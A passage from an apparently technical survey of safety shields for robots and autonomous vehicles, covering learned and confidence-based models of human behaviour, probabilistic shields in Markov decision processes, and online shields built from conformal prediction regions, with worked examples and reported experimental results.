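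Both conditions require more recordings for a more flexible set. A band with an upper and a lower limit at each of 30 time steps has 60 limits, so the simple formula requires 2,677 recordings. Both conditions also assume that the set contains every recording. A designer who discards outliers after looking at the data needs more recordings to compensate.

As with forecast errors, the independent sample is the whole walk, so the box must contain every velocity from each walk. At most four walks then determine the box's sides, and the formula still gives 437, but this is now a number of walks. The sample may have to be larger still, such as all the data from one driver. The 1,000 lane changes are close to 1,000 samples if the shield will only ever meet those ten drivers, but if it will meet strangers, they are closer to ten.

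Counting by walks also guarantees, with probability at least 95%, that a new pedestrian's velocity stays in the box for the whole encounter, as the winning-region argument requires. The car then avoids a collision with at least the same probability if it starts in the winning region, the solution of the game is accurate, and people don't walk differently because of how the relaxed shield lets the car drive. However, one sprinter among the 437 still brings back the worst case.

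A single box also doesn't adapt to the situation. Shih (2019), in *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior*, argues that a set fitted to repeated approaches from similar starting positions won't suit vehicles that meet at a new angle. Shih instead uses a learned model to predict the limits from the situation. The model takes the relative position and heading of two vehicles, along with worst-case safety values from the game, and estimates how likely the human operator is to choose each steering input. The lowest and highest of the most likely inputs become the limits for the next step. Adding increasingly wide margins produces nested reachable sets, and each set's probability is the share of human trajectories that stay entirely inside it.

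In experiments with eight participants, these shares ranged from 75% to 100%. The maximum-likelihood version of the model treats single moments as independent during training, which they aren't. Counting whole trajectories at the end is sounder, but eight people are very few to represent everyone the vehicle might meet.

### Trusting the model less when it predicts badly

A box fitted in advance stays the same even when the person in front of the car is plainly behaving unlike the people in the recordings. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, adjust the forecast during the encounter. They start from a standard model of human choice, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

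$$P(u \mid x; \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}$$

Here $Q(x,u)$ measures how well action $u$ serves the person's goal. In the example Fisac and colleagues give, it is the negative of the sum of the step's length and the distance left to the goal afterwards. Cognitive scientists interpret $\beta$ as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues interpret it as confidence in the model, because a sensible person looks irrational to a robot whose model leaves out the coffee spill she is walking around.

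Suppose a person can step 1 m in one of four directions and her goal is far away. Up to a constant, a step towards the goal scores 0, a step to either side scores −1 and a step back scores −2. With $\beta = 10$, the model gives the step towards the goal a probability of 99.99%. With $\beta = 0.05$, it gives that step 26%, a step to each side 25% and the step back 24%.

Each observed step then updates the belief about $\beta$ by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each value by the likelihood it gave to the step and rescales. Starting from even odds between the two values, one sideways step cuts the probability of $\beta = 10$ to about 0.02%. One step towards the goal would have raised it to only 79%. After the sideways step, it takes seven steps towards the goal before the high value is again the more probable one. So trust collapses quickly and returns slowly, which is what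 a shield needs. (The actual system uses about ten values of $\beta$ and lets the belief drift back towards uniform, so that old observations count for less.)

The robot forecasts the person's position by applying the action probabilities one step at a time. When $\beta$ is high, nearly all the probability stays close to the direct path. When $\beta$ is low, the actions are almost equally likely, and the forecast spreads over everywhere the person could reach under the model.

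The spread forecast is still weaker than a worst-case set. In the four-direction example, even with all steps equally likely, the probability of four consecutive steps straight towards the road is $(1/4)^4$, or about 0.4%. The planner of Fisac and colleagues rejects a point on the robot's path if the collision probability there exceeds 1%, so it could ignore that walk. They also approximate the collision risk of a whole path by the risk at its riskiest moment, which they acknowledge is optimistic, and rely on frequent replanning to compensate.

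The tests replayed 48 recorded walks by 16 people to a simulated quadcopter. When people walked directly to a goal that the robot knew, adapting $\beta$ made little difference. When people had to go around a spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than versions with $\beta$ fixed at 10 or at 0.05, which both came closer to people. When the robot didn't know the person's goal, all three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster. The version with $\beta$ fixed at 0.05 always had low confidence in its predictions and still came too close in the spill test, which fits the concern that a spread-out probability forecast can lead to less caution than its width suggests. The replayed people could not react to the quadcopter, which matches the method's assumption that people don't.

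If the likelihood is wrong, the stated collision probability no longer holds. Lowering $\beta$ reduces the effect of the error by flattening the distribution over actions, but it cannot add an action that the model lacks. In the quadcopter example, the model assumes that the person either stands still or walks at an estimated speed, which is a running average of recent measurements. Someone who breaks into a run will move faster than the model predicts, whatever the value of $\beta$, until the average rises to match. Confidence is also based only on past behaviour. While a pedestrian waits at the kerb, confidence in a model that predicts waiting keeps rising, so it is highest just before she steps out.

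### Removing unlikely actions before computing reach

Planning with probabilities of positions requires those probabilities to be roughly right. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) needs less accuracy because it uses the model only to separate likely actions from unlikely ones. The method removes every action whose probability under the current belief is below a threshold, treats the rest as equally possible, and computes all the positions a person could reach with them. It updates the belief during this computation, because each predicted step would change which actions the robot considers likely at the next one. The planner avoids the resulting region, but a designer could also put the same action set into the safety game.

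In the main example, the robot's model included two goals that a person might be walking to, but she walked straight ahead to a third goal between them. A full Bayesian forecast assigned too little probability to the positions in front of her, and the robot collided with her in simulation. The thresholded set contained those positions, and the robot passed safely. An experiment with a real wheeled robot and a human participant confirmed that the method works when the person's goal is missing from the model.

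So a forecast can still work when a type is missing. Bansal and colleagues state that a wrong prior does no harm if every action that is likely enough under the person's true goal is also likely enough under the robot's current belief. The forecast then includes any path made up of such actions.

It's easy to violate this condition. Suppose the two goals lie 45° to the left and right, and the model expects headings around each goal with a standard deviation of 45°, as in the paper. With even odds on the goals, walking straight ahead has a probability density of 0.31 per radian, so a threshold of 0.2 keeps it. But suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that she is going left, and she is going right. The heading straight towards the right-hand goal has a density of only 0.16, so the threshold removes the heading she is most likely to take. A threshold of 0.1 would keep it. A more systematic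 fix is to multiply the threshold by the lowest probability that the robot's belief might assign to the true goal. With a 20% belief in the right-hand goal, a threshold of $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ keeps every action that has a density of at least 0.2 under that goal.

A fixed density threshold also works badly when the model's prediction is very uncertain. If every heading is equally likely, each has a density of $1/(2\pi)$, about 0.16 per radian, so a threshold of 0.2 removes them all and leaves an empty action set, when the shield should return to the worst case. It is safer to remove the least likely actions until a fixed share of the total probability is gone, because the remaining set then widens as the distribution flattens.

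The same computation shows how long it may take to identify someone's behaviour. In one example, a person walks either roughly straight or in random directions, and the predictor initially assigns a 10% probability to the first hypothesis. Bansal and colleagues find that if she does walk roughly straight, this probability takes between 3.2 s and 11.2 s to reach 90%. It takes longest when she keeps walking 15° off the expected line, which is the least typical behaviour that still counts as likely. They suggest that a robot should guard against both hypotheses for the full 11.2 s. A car that will reach a pedestrian within 4 s would therefore be unable to relax its shield before reaching her.

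### Looking up reachable tubes by confidence

When confidence changes, so do the opponent's likely actions and the states it could reach. Recomputing those states during a drive is usually too slow, so Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, compute a tube in advance for a range of limits on another car's steering and acceleration. The tube is the set of all states the car can reach at any time in the next 3 s. They add the limits to the state variables as constants and solve a single reachability problem with 14 variables. That is too many to solve on a grid, so they train a neural network to approximate the solution. At run time the shield inserts the current limits, and a collision check takes 0.0037 s on average.

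The limits come from Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts a mean and a variance for the other driver's actions. A confidence value between 0.03 and 1 divides the variance, so the standard deviation grows by a factor of up to 5.8 as the predictions get worse. The shield then keeps the central range of actions that holds a fixed share of the probability. This avoids an empty set, because the range widens whenever the distribution spreads.

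They chose two scenes from the nuScenes driving recordings in which they expected the predictor to do badly. In one, a car makes a U-turn from the rightmost lane in front of a car travelling at 21 m/s. With the confidence adjustment, the approaching car detected the conflict 52 m before the stop line and stopped with moderate braking of 4.2 m/s². Without it, the car detected the conflict at 10 m and crashed, since stopping takes 22 m even when braking at 10 m/s². In the other scene, a driver ran a stop sign while the cars around him stayed still, which led the predictor to expect him to stay still too. The conflict was detected at 48 m with the adjustment and at 6 m without it, and again only the adjusted version avoided the crash.

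Two scenes can show that the mechanism works, but not how reliably. Nakamura and Bansal also hand-tuned the lowest confidence value until the car was safe in the same two scenes.

The method keeps only 7.5% of the probability, a share chosen so that the tubes resemble those from earlier work based on random sampling. At full confidence, the range extends less than a tenth of a standard deviation either side of the mean. At the lowest confidence, it contains only about 41% of the values that the predictor originally expected for each control input. The tubes can still contain most real paths because they allow a driver to hold an extreme action for the full 3 s, which few drivers do. But the 7.5% is a tuning parameter with no direct link to the probability that a car stays inside its tube. In the test by Muthali and colleagues, regions from this method fell short of their target coverage.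 An error in the predicted variance or in the network's approximation of the tube can void a safety claim, and the method bounds neither error.

### Making the belief part of the game

The tubes take the shield's present confidence as given for the next 3 s. Hu and colleagues let the belief change inside the game itself. Each opponent has a hidden type $\theta$, such as pedestrian or Segway rider, and each type has a known action set $\mathcal{O}_\theta(x)$. The shield holds a belief $b(\theta)$, the probability of each type, and updates it after every observed action. The opponent action set is the union over all types that are still probable enough:

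$$\mathcal{O}(x,b) = \bigcup_{\theta:\; b(\theta)\,\ge\,\epsilon_\theta} \mathcal{O}_\theta(x)$$

The designer chooses the threshold $\epsilon_\theta$, and setting it to zero restores the worst case over all types. The value function now depends on both the position and the belief, because each hypothetical opponent action changes the opponent's position and the shield's next belief.

In the published example, both types can move at up to 0.75 m/s in one direction. In the other direction, a pedestrian can move at up to 2 m/s either way, while a Segway rider can move at up to 8 m/s but only one way. The threshold is 0.2. Over the 2 s that the car at the kerb needs to stop, the three possible beliefs give these distances:

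| Types still above the threshold | Reach in the rider's direction | Reach in the opposite direction | Area reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and Segway rider | 16 m | 4 m | 60 m² |
| Segway rider only | 16 m | 0 m | 48 m² |
| Pedestrian only | 4 m | 4 m | 24 m² |

When the probability of a Segway falls from 21% to 19%, the reach in the rider's direction drops abruptly from 16 m to 4 m. No other method in this section reacts this strongly to such a small change in evidence, so the result depends heavily on how the belief changes.

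Hu and colleagues use Bayes' rule to update the belief about the other agent's type. The likelihood for each type is a normal distribution centered on the middle of its action set, which is 0 m/s for the pedestrian and 4 m/s for the Segway rider. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 m/s for both and the two types start out equally likely. A single observation of someone standing still then lowers the probability of a Segway rider to 12%, and the shield drops that type. If the person moves at 1 m/s in the rider's direction, the same reduction takes two observations. At exactly 2 m/s, the motion is equally likely under both types, so the belief doesn't change.

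If the person standing still is instead a Segway rider who sets off at 8 m/s, the next update raises the probability of a Segway to 98%, and the shield restores the larger set at once. But with a step of half a second, the rider has already travelled 4 m, and the pedestrian in the kerb example stood only 2.5 m from the car's path. The guarantee excludes this case through what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis, the assumption that before each action the shield has given at least the threshold probability to some type that could take that action. If no such type meets the threshold when the agent acts, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the belief is correct one step later.

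Looking ahead within the game doesn't protect against this rider. Once the shield has ruled out a Segway, the game allows speeds of at most 2 m/s in his direction. None of those speeds makes a Segway more probable under this likelihood, so the type never comes back in the game's calculation. Looking ahead does help in the opposite case. If the shield has ruled out a pedestrian, the game still allows the rider to slow to below 2 m/s, which makes a pedestrian more probable and may bring back movement in the other direction. The game accounts for that possibility in advance.

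In the simulations with five state variables, Hu and colleagues also ran a policy that used the same threshold but planned as if the current list of types were final. It failed in 3.1% of the 1,000 encounters that the belief-space shield had completed without a failure, and it took about half a second longer on average than the shield. A policy that guarded only against the most probable type failed in 11%.

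The prior can violate the inference hypothesis before the encounter begins. If one person in ten at a crossing rides a Segway, an accurate prior of 10% is below a threshold of 20%, and the shield ignores riders until one moves fast enough to be recognized. The threshold for a rare but dangerous type therefore has to be lower than its prior probability. Thresholds also have to fall as more types are added. With six equally probable types, each has a probability of about 17%, so a common threshold of 20% would exclude them all and leave the set of opponent actions empty.

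A wrong likelihood causes harm more slowly, by moving the belief the wrong way or too far with each observation. In the example above, a standard deviation of 1 m/s instead of 2 m/s would make each observation count four times as much on the logarithmic scale. A person moving at 1 m/s would then be taken for a pedestrian after one observation instead of two. An opponent can also deliberately choose actions that keep the belief misleading. If a type is missing from the list, the belief cannot represent it. For example, a Segway rider who crosses in the opposite direction at 5 m/s fits neither action set. The probabilities of the two listed types must still add up to one, so the belief will settle on one of them, possibly with great confidence.

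Hu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold by testing the inference on a large dataset, which can be done with the rank rule of conformal prediction. Each step of a recorded encounter is given the highest probability that the belief assigned to any type that could have taken the next action. The lowest of these numbers is the encounter's score. With 99 recorded encounters, setting a common threshold at the fifth smallest score means that the inference hypothesis holds throughout a new encounter with a probability of at least 95%. The recorded encounters must be exchangeable with those the shield will face. The guarantee also covers errors in the prior and the likelihood, because the scores are computed from the belief that includes those errors. An encounter scores zero if it contains an action that no listed type could have taken. If five or more encounters score zero, the rule sets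 the threshold to zero, which is a useful sign that a type is missing, but even the full list of types does not cover the behaviour in those encounters.

The types can come from a learned predictor instead of a hand-written list. In another simulation, Hu and colleagues took the 64 trajectories that a neural network predicted for another car at an intersection and defined a small set of actions around each one. Position and belief together then had 200 variables, so they could only approximate the value function, without a guarantee. They studied only one intersection.

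Inference will sometimes fail, so Hu tried to predict where. He trained a classifier on a million simulated starting states to recognise those from which the opponent is likely to leave the assumed set of actions. It rejected 4.67% of test states and misclassified 0.92%. He then certified the belief-space shield using sampled runs. The shield takes control only in states that the classifier accepts. In the others, the system hands control back to a human driver or switches to a more cautious shield.

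## Learning a probabilistic opponent model for a shield with discrete states

The action sets in the previous section leave out how likely each remaining action is, so an action that people take once in a hundred encounters restricts the shield as much as one they take every time. If a finite number of states can describe the situation, as with robots in a network of warehouse corridors, the designer can keep the probabilities. The shield then limits the chance of harm instead of ruling it out.

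### The risk of an action

The usual model is a Markov decision process. It consists of states $x$, the agent's actions $u$, and a probability $P(x' \mid x,u)$ for each next state $x'$. The opponent is part of these probabilities. If it replies to action $u$ in state $x$ with move $o$ with probability $B(o \mid x,u)$, then

$$P(x' \mid x,u) = \sum_{o:\ f(x,u,o)=x'} B(o \mid x,u).$$

The risk $r_h(x,u)$ of an action is the probability of reaching a failure state within $h$ steps if the agent takes $u$ now and the safest actions afterwards:

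$$r_h(x,u) = \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,u)\,\rho_{h-1}(x'), \qquad \rho_h(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is a failure state,} \\ \min_{u} r_h(x,u) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with $\rho_0(x) = 0$ for every state that is not a failure. The computation works backwards like that of the safety game, but it averages over the opponent's replies where the game takes the worst one.

An absolute threshold $\lambda$ allows an action if $r_h(x,u) \le \lambda$. If no action passes, the shield can fall back on the least risky ones. A relative threshold $\delta$ between 0 and 1 compares each action with the safest one and allows it if

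$$\delta \cdot r_h(x,u) \;\le\; \min_{u'} r_h(x,u').$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. It therefore always allows at least one action, but if the safest has a risk of 30%, it also allows one with a risk of 60%. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any.

### Pac-Man and a warehouse

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues proposed the relative threshold in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), published in 2020 as *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*. Earlier shields had mostly tried to rule out failure completely.

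They estimated the opponents' behaviour by recording, in small practice arenas, how often each opponent took each possible turn while the agent was in a certain zone relative to it, such as nearby and to the north. They then divided each count by the total to get the probabilities $B$. Using zones takes less data than using exact positions, and the model carries over to larger maps, provided the opponent behaves the same way wherever the agent is within a zone.

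In the arcade game Pac-Man, the agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts try to catch it. The shield looked ten steps ahead. Jansen and colleagues chose a short horizon partly because errors in the learned model accumulate over time. These are the results over 300 training games:

| Maze | Games won without / with shield | Average score without / with shield |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 4% / 84% | −360 / 535 |
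| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 4% / 40% | −196 / 254 |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 1% / 7% | −221 / −41 |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 0% / 0% | −129 / 340 |

In the second experiment, a forklift delivered packages among other forklifts. It completed 16% of its training episodes without a shield and 71% with a shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit.

With three or four ghosts, the shielded agent still got surrounded, which Jansen and colleagues attributed to the ten-step horizon. The way they combined the risks from the ghosts may also have contributed. To save computation, they calculated the risk from each ghost separately, assuming that the agent evades that ghost as well as possible, and treated the captures as independent events. But the best escape from one ghost may lead straight to another, so this method can underestimate the combined risk.

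### Many small risks in one run

A limit on the risk of each action is not a limit on the risk of the whole run, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. In one of their examples, a robot has to pass three junctions. At each of the first two, it can wait, which is safe, or go first, with a 10% chance of a collision. At the third, it cannot avoid a 10% chance of a collision. The absolute threshold is 20%.

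At the first junction, the shield allows the robot to go first at a risk of $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$, because the calculation assumes that the robot will wait at the second. At the second junction, the calculation no longer includes the first junction and gives 19% again. A robot that never waits therefore collides with probability $1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%$, although the shield allowed each of its actions. With ten optional junctions instead of two, the shield would still allow every action at 19%, and the robot would collide in 69% of runs.

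One shield allowed any action whose risk was within a fixed amount of the safest action's. In a power-management task where at most 1% of runs were supposed to fail, this shield blocked nothing, and an agent that ignored safety failed with a probability of 47.9%. A shield with a relative threshold was too strict because every benchmark had a policy with no risk, so the shield allowed no risky actions.

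To limit the risk of a run, a shield has to keep track of the risks the agent has already taken. Even then, Heck and colleagues prove that no shield of the usual kind can enforce such a limit in every process without interfering with some safe policies. Suppose the limit is 50%, and chance sends a robot into a left or a right corridor with equal probability. In each corridor, the robot can either drive safely or crash for certain. A policy that crashes in only one corridor meets the limit, but one that crashes in both does not. When the robot is about to crash on the left, the shield can't determine which kind of policy the robot is following, because it has no information about what the robot would have done on the right.

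Heck and colleagues settle for shields that are safe and cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. To approach this, they go through logged choices one at a time and allow each only if the worst policy the shield would then permit still meets the limit. For the power-management agent, this brought the failure probability down to 1.0% with 79.2% of actions allowed, though a shield that permitted no avoidable risk already allowed 77.1%. The gain was much larger for a delivery drone with a 20% limit, where the share of allowed actions rose from 20.7% to 65.6%. They also show that extending the shield mid-run can break the guarantee even if each version is safe, so they update it only between runs. All of this requires the designer to know the exact probabilities.

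### Three failures in sixty encounters

Learned probabilities are approximate. Suppose a robot and a human forklift driver share a junction. The driver yielded in 57 of 60 recorded encounters, all with a supervisor ready to stop the robot. Without the supervisor, the robot would collide if it went first and the driver did not yield. The shield has an absolute threshold of 0.12.

The estimated probability that the driver fails to yield is 3/60, or 0.05, so a shield that uses the estimate lets the robot go first. But if the true rate were 0.12, three or fewer failures in 60 encounters would still occur about 6% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin for this error. With probability at least $1-\tau$, the observed frequency in $n$ independent encounters differs from the true probability by at most

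$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2n}}.$$

For $\tau = 0.05$ and $n = 60$ the margin is 0.175, and with ten times the data it is 0.055:

| Driver yielded in | Estimated failure rate | Upper end of the 95% interval | Decision from the estimate | Decision from the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 of 60 | 0.05 | 0.225 | allow | block |
| 570 of 600 | 0.05 | 0.105 | allow | allow |

At this failure rate, the upper end drops below 0.12 after about 380 encounters.

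Estimation error is worse than it looks in a single case, because a shield selects actions that appear safe. Suppose there are 100 junctions, each with a true failure rate of 0.15, which is over the threshold. With 60 encounters recorded at each, around 30 junctions will show seven failures or fewer and pass the test. The shield then allows entry to these junctions because their recorded failure rates happen to be too low, and a robot optimised to save time will use them.

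The intervals must also all be right at the same time. If the model contains 1,000 estimated probabilities and the allowed chance that at least one interval is wrong is 5%, a union bound gives each interval an allowed error probability of 0.005%. The Hoeffding margin for 600 encounters then grows to 0.094, the upper end is 0.144, and the shield blocks the robot again. A Clopper–Pearson interval is tighter because it uses the binomial distribution instead of a general bound. For the same counts and confidence, its upper end is about 0.096, so the shield lets the robot go.

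### Letting the opponent choose within the intervals

A robust decision process replaces each distribution $P(\cdot \mid x,u)$ by a set $\mathcal{P}(x,u)$ of distributions that the data do not rule out. An imagined adversary picks the worst one, and the risk of an action becomes

$$r_h(x,u) = \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(x,u)} \sum_{x'} \mu(x')\,\rho_{h-1}(x').$$

When the set comes from intervals, the maximum is easy to find: each outcome starts at the lower end of its interval, and the remaining probability goes to the most dangerous outcomes first. Suppose the probability that the driver yields is between 0.75 and 0.95, that he stops halfway between 0.03 and 0.20, and that he drives through between 0.01 and 0.10. Stopping halfway leads to a collision one time in five, and driving through always does. The lower ends add up to 0.79, which leaves 0.21. Of this, 0.09 goes to driving through,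 which brings it to its upper limit, and the other 0.12 goes to stopping halfway. The worst-case risk is $0.10 + 0.15 \times 0.2 = 0.13$, compared with 0.058 for point estimates of 0.87, 0.09 and 0.04.

The learned model lies between two familiar cases. If the set contains a single distribution, the process is an ordinary Markov decision process. If it contains every distribution over the opponent's moves, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst move, which recovers the safety game. Each new recording narrows the set and relaxes the shield slightly.

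Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine such sets with a limit on the whole run. Their method has three stages:

1. Sample transitions for every state and action in a simulator, and compute Clopper–Pearson intervals that all hold together with a chosen confidence.
2. Compute the worst-case risk of every state by repeating the robust recursion.
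3. Train the agent with reinforcement learning, allowing only choices that keep within a risk budget.

The budget starts at $p$, the accepted failure probability for the run. With each action, the agent also declares its budget for each possible next state. Each state must receive at least its unavoidable worst-case risk, and the average budget over next states, under the worst distribution in the set, may not exceed the current budget. Suppose the budget is 12% and an action leads to state A or B with equal probability, with unavoidable risks of 2% and 6%. The agent may assign 12% to both, 2% to A and 22% to B, or 18% to A and 6% to B.

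Since a failure state has a risk of 1, it must receive a budget of 1. The average budget never rises, so the probability of reaching a failure state can't exceed $p$ for any policy that obeys the shield and any distribution in the sets. This bound also holds in the real process if the sets contain the true probabilities, which they do with the chosen confidence. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove a converse. With exact worst-case risks, and under some conditions on how the model simplifies the environment, the best policy that obeys the shield earns as much reward as the best policy that is safe for all the distributions. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues. In the example with two corridors, the agent has to assign its 50% budget before it knows where chance will send it, and this assignment shows in advance which of the two policies it is following.

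An outcome may be possible even if nobody has observed it. If no driver reverses in 600 encounters, the interval for the probability of reversing still extends above zero. The designer must either know which outcomes are possible or assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability, so that enough samples would have revealed it.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, using 95% confidence and between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Their robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be built. With few samples, the sets were sometimes too wide for any shield to exist, notably in one Pac-Man variant. A comparison shield that used point estimates often earned good rewards but frequently missed the safety level at small and moderate sample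 sizes. As the number of samples increased, rewards under the robust shields came close to those with a known model. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, with three random seeds, and a shield with a failure rate of about 6% could still complete 45 episodes without a failure. The tests are therefore much weaker evidence for the guarantee than the proof is, but they do show that the point-estimate shield can miss the required safety level.

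### Learning the model while acting

Sampling every state and action requires a simulator that already behaves like the opponent, which may not exist for a human driver. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead collect the data while the agent learns its task. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. After every 1,000 episodes, the method re-estimates the probabilities from all the transitions observed so far and computes a new shield.

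By default, the shield allows an action if its worst-case risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. Brorholt and colleagues compared smoothed point estimates, Hoeffding intervals, and intervals that start from an initial guess and are updated with data. Only the Hoeffding intervals have a guarantee for finite data, but they sometimes stayed too wide to be useful, so the shield uses the updated intervals by default.

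A cautious shield can prevent its own improvement, because it blocks unfamiliar actions whose intervals are wide and so never gets the data that would narrow them. Brorholt and colleagues address this by letting the agent ignore the shield in 5% of steps and pick at random from all actions. In a 20-step episode, the agent has a 64% chance of ignoring the shield at least once. The method can reduce failures during training, but it doesn't guarantee that they stay below a limit.

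They ran every configuration 100 times on five tasks. In one, the agent earned more near a gravity well but could fall in. The final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and in about 4% with the adaptive shield. The adaptive shield also lowered the agent's average reward from 30.4 to 8.3, whereas the agent averaged 19.9 with a shield that knew the true probabilities. In another task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one whose risk was spread over 100 steps. With a lookahead of up to 75 steps, the agent took the risky road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps or more, it took the safe road.

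Only one of the five tasks had a moving opponent, an aircraft that changed altitude at random. In that task the shield learned most slowly and the final policy was least safe, with 8.3% of episodes unsafe. Updating the shield more often made the policy less safe, with 12.9% of episodes unsafe when it was updated every 250 episodes and 7.0% when it was updated every 2,000. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds an imperfect route and collects most of its data there. The intervals along that route become narrow, so the route looks safer than better ones the agent has hardly tried, and the shield keeps the agent on it. Worst-case reasoning about each interval therefore doesn't ensure a safer policy when the agent's choices determine which intervals are narrow.

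### An opponent who learns

All these shields assume that the opponent's choice probabilities depend only on the modelled state, which includes the move the agent has just made, and not on how earlier encounters went. Brorholt and colleagues explicitly assume that the environment does not change, and the intervals of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require all samples for a state and action to come from one fixed distribution.

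This assumption fails if the forklift driver changes her behaviour as she learns. Suppose that over the 600 recorded encounters she gradually notices that the robot always stops for her, because the supervisor stops it. She fails to yield 3 times in the first 300 encounters, 7 times in the next 200 and 20 times in the last 100. The total is still 30 of 600, so the interval still ends at 0.105 and the shield lets the robot go first. But her failure rate over the last 100 encounters is 0.20, well over the threshold of 0.12. At best, the interval describes her average behaviour over the whole record, but the robot's safety depends on how she behaves now.

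The robust process tolerates some learning by the driver because its adversary can choose a different distribution at every step and can base that choice on the full history so far. The guarantee would still hold if the driver's rate varied but always stayed below 0.105. It fails here because the driver's rate of 20% lies outside the set.

Adding her experience to the state would restore the assumption in theory. But a state that includes the number of past encounters occurs only once for each driver, and a single observation gives an interval too wide to relax the shield. A coarser summary, such as whether the robot stopped last time, needs less data but works only if it captures what she has learned from. The software tool by Pranger and Könighofer offers a mixed model for designers who have no such summary or who expect a rival to change its behaviour on purpose. In this model, the wheels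 still slip with a known probability, but the opponent always makes the worst move. The shield is therefore relaxed for the rest of the environment but not for that opponent.

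## Computing the shield from the region while the system runs

A designer can compute the shields of the previous section between runs, but not a shield built on prediction regions, because each region surrounds a forecast that changes with every observation. The robot therefore computes a new shield in every control cycle, and a plan that was safe in one cycle may not be safe in the next.

### One control cycle

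Sheng, Yu and colleagues describe such a shield in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*. Their robot crosses a grid among pedestrians. It picks a compass direction and then moves one cell with a probability of 10% or two cells with a probability of 90%. Its sensors are noisy, so it knows which block of four cells it is in but not which cell. Each cycle goes as follows:

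1. Observe the pedestrians and update the set of cells that the robot may be in.
2. Forecast the pedestrians' positions for each of the next $H$ steps.
3. Fetch the radius $r_\tau$ of the prediction region for each step $\tau$. (It comes from recent forecast errors, through an updating rule that the next section explains.)
4. For each step, mark as unsafe every cell that is closer to a forecast position than the radius plus a fixed safety distance $d$.
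5. Compute the winning region backwards from step $H$.
6. Block the actions that could take the robot out of the winning region, carry out the best of the others, and start again.

For one pedestrian with forecast positions $\hat y_\tau$, steps 4 and 5 compute

$$F_\tau = \{\, c : \|c - \hat y_\tau\| < d + r_\tau \,\}, \qquad W_H = \{\, c : c \notin F_H \,\},$$

$$W_\tau = \{\, c \notin F_\tau : \text{some action leads only to cells in } W_{\tau+1} \,\}.$$

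A cell can be unsafe at step 1 and safe at step 3, once the pedestrian has moved on. The backward pass removes cells that are safe now but have no way out, such as a cell in an alley whose exits will all soon be inside a region. Because the robot's position is uncertain, the actual computation uses sets of cells. A set belongs to the winning region only if all its cells are safe and a single action works for all of them.

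In the worked example, the pedestrian is at (16.702, 9.726). The forecast is (17.334, 9.711) after one step and (17.947, 9.743) after two, with radii of 0.736 and 1.329. Adding each radius to the safety distance of 2 means the robot has to stay 2.736 away from the first point and 3.329 away from the second. If the robot goes east from (17, 5) to (18, 5), it is 4.76 from the first point, which is safe. Going north from there could take it to (18, 7), which is 2.74 from the second point and therefore too close, so the shield blocks north at (18, 5). With a radius of zero, the required distance would be 2 and the shield would allow the move.

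The move north might also end at (18, 6), which is far enough away, but the shield still blocks it because a single unsafe outcome is enough to block an action, however improbable. The shield assumes the worst case for the robot's own motion and treats only the pedestrian's motion statistically.

To choose among the allowed actions, the robot uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of random continuations and favours the actions that did best. The shield cuts unsafe branches out of the simulated tree, so the search also accounts for actions the shield will block later. In the experiments, simulations ran up to 200 steps ahead, but the shield covered only the first three. Building and applying the shield raised planning time from 0.28 s to 0.35 s per step. The search represents the robot's possible positions by a random sample, and the guarantee assumes that this sample is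 close to perfect.

### Results among recorded pedestrians

Sheng and colleagues tested the shield on recorded pedestrian paths from three datasets, ETH, Hotel and GC. The recorded people could not react to the robot. The table gives the share of time steps at which the robot kept the safety distance, averaged over 100 runs. The target was 95%.

| Recordings and number of pedestrians | No shield | Shield with radius zero | Shield with calibrated radius |
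|---|---|---|---|
| ETH, 45 | 0.893 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| ETH, 65 | 0.872 | 0.943 | 0.967 |
| Hotel, 35 | 0.944 | 0.969 | 0.988 |
| Hotel, 55 | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.982 |
| GC, 160 | 0.910 | 0.943 | 0.963 |
| GC, 200 | 0.895 | 0.931 | 0.951 |

The unshielded robot was also penalized for collisions, but it lost 10 points for each one and gained 1,000 for reaching its destination. With 45 ETH pedestrians, the calibrated radius cut the share of unsafe steps from 5.7% to 2.6% and added about half a second to the journey. In the dense GC crowd of 160, the journey took 39 s without a shield, 67 s with a radius of zero and 71 s with the calibrated radius. Most of the delay therefore came from using a shield at all, and the statistical margin added only 4 s.

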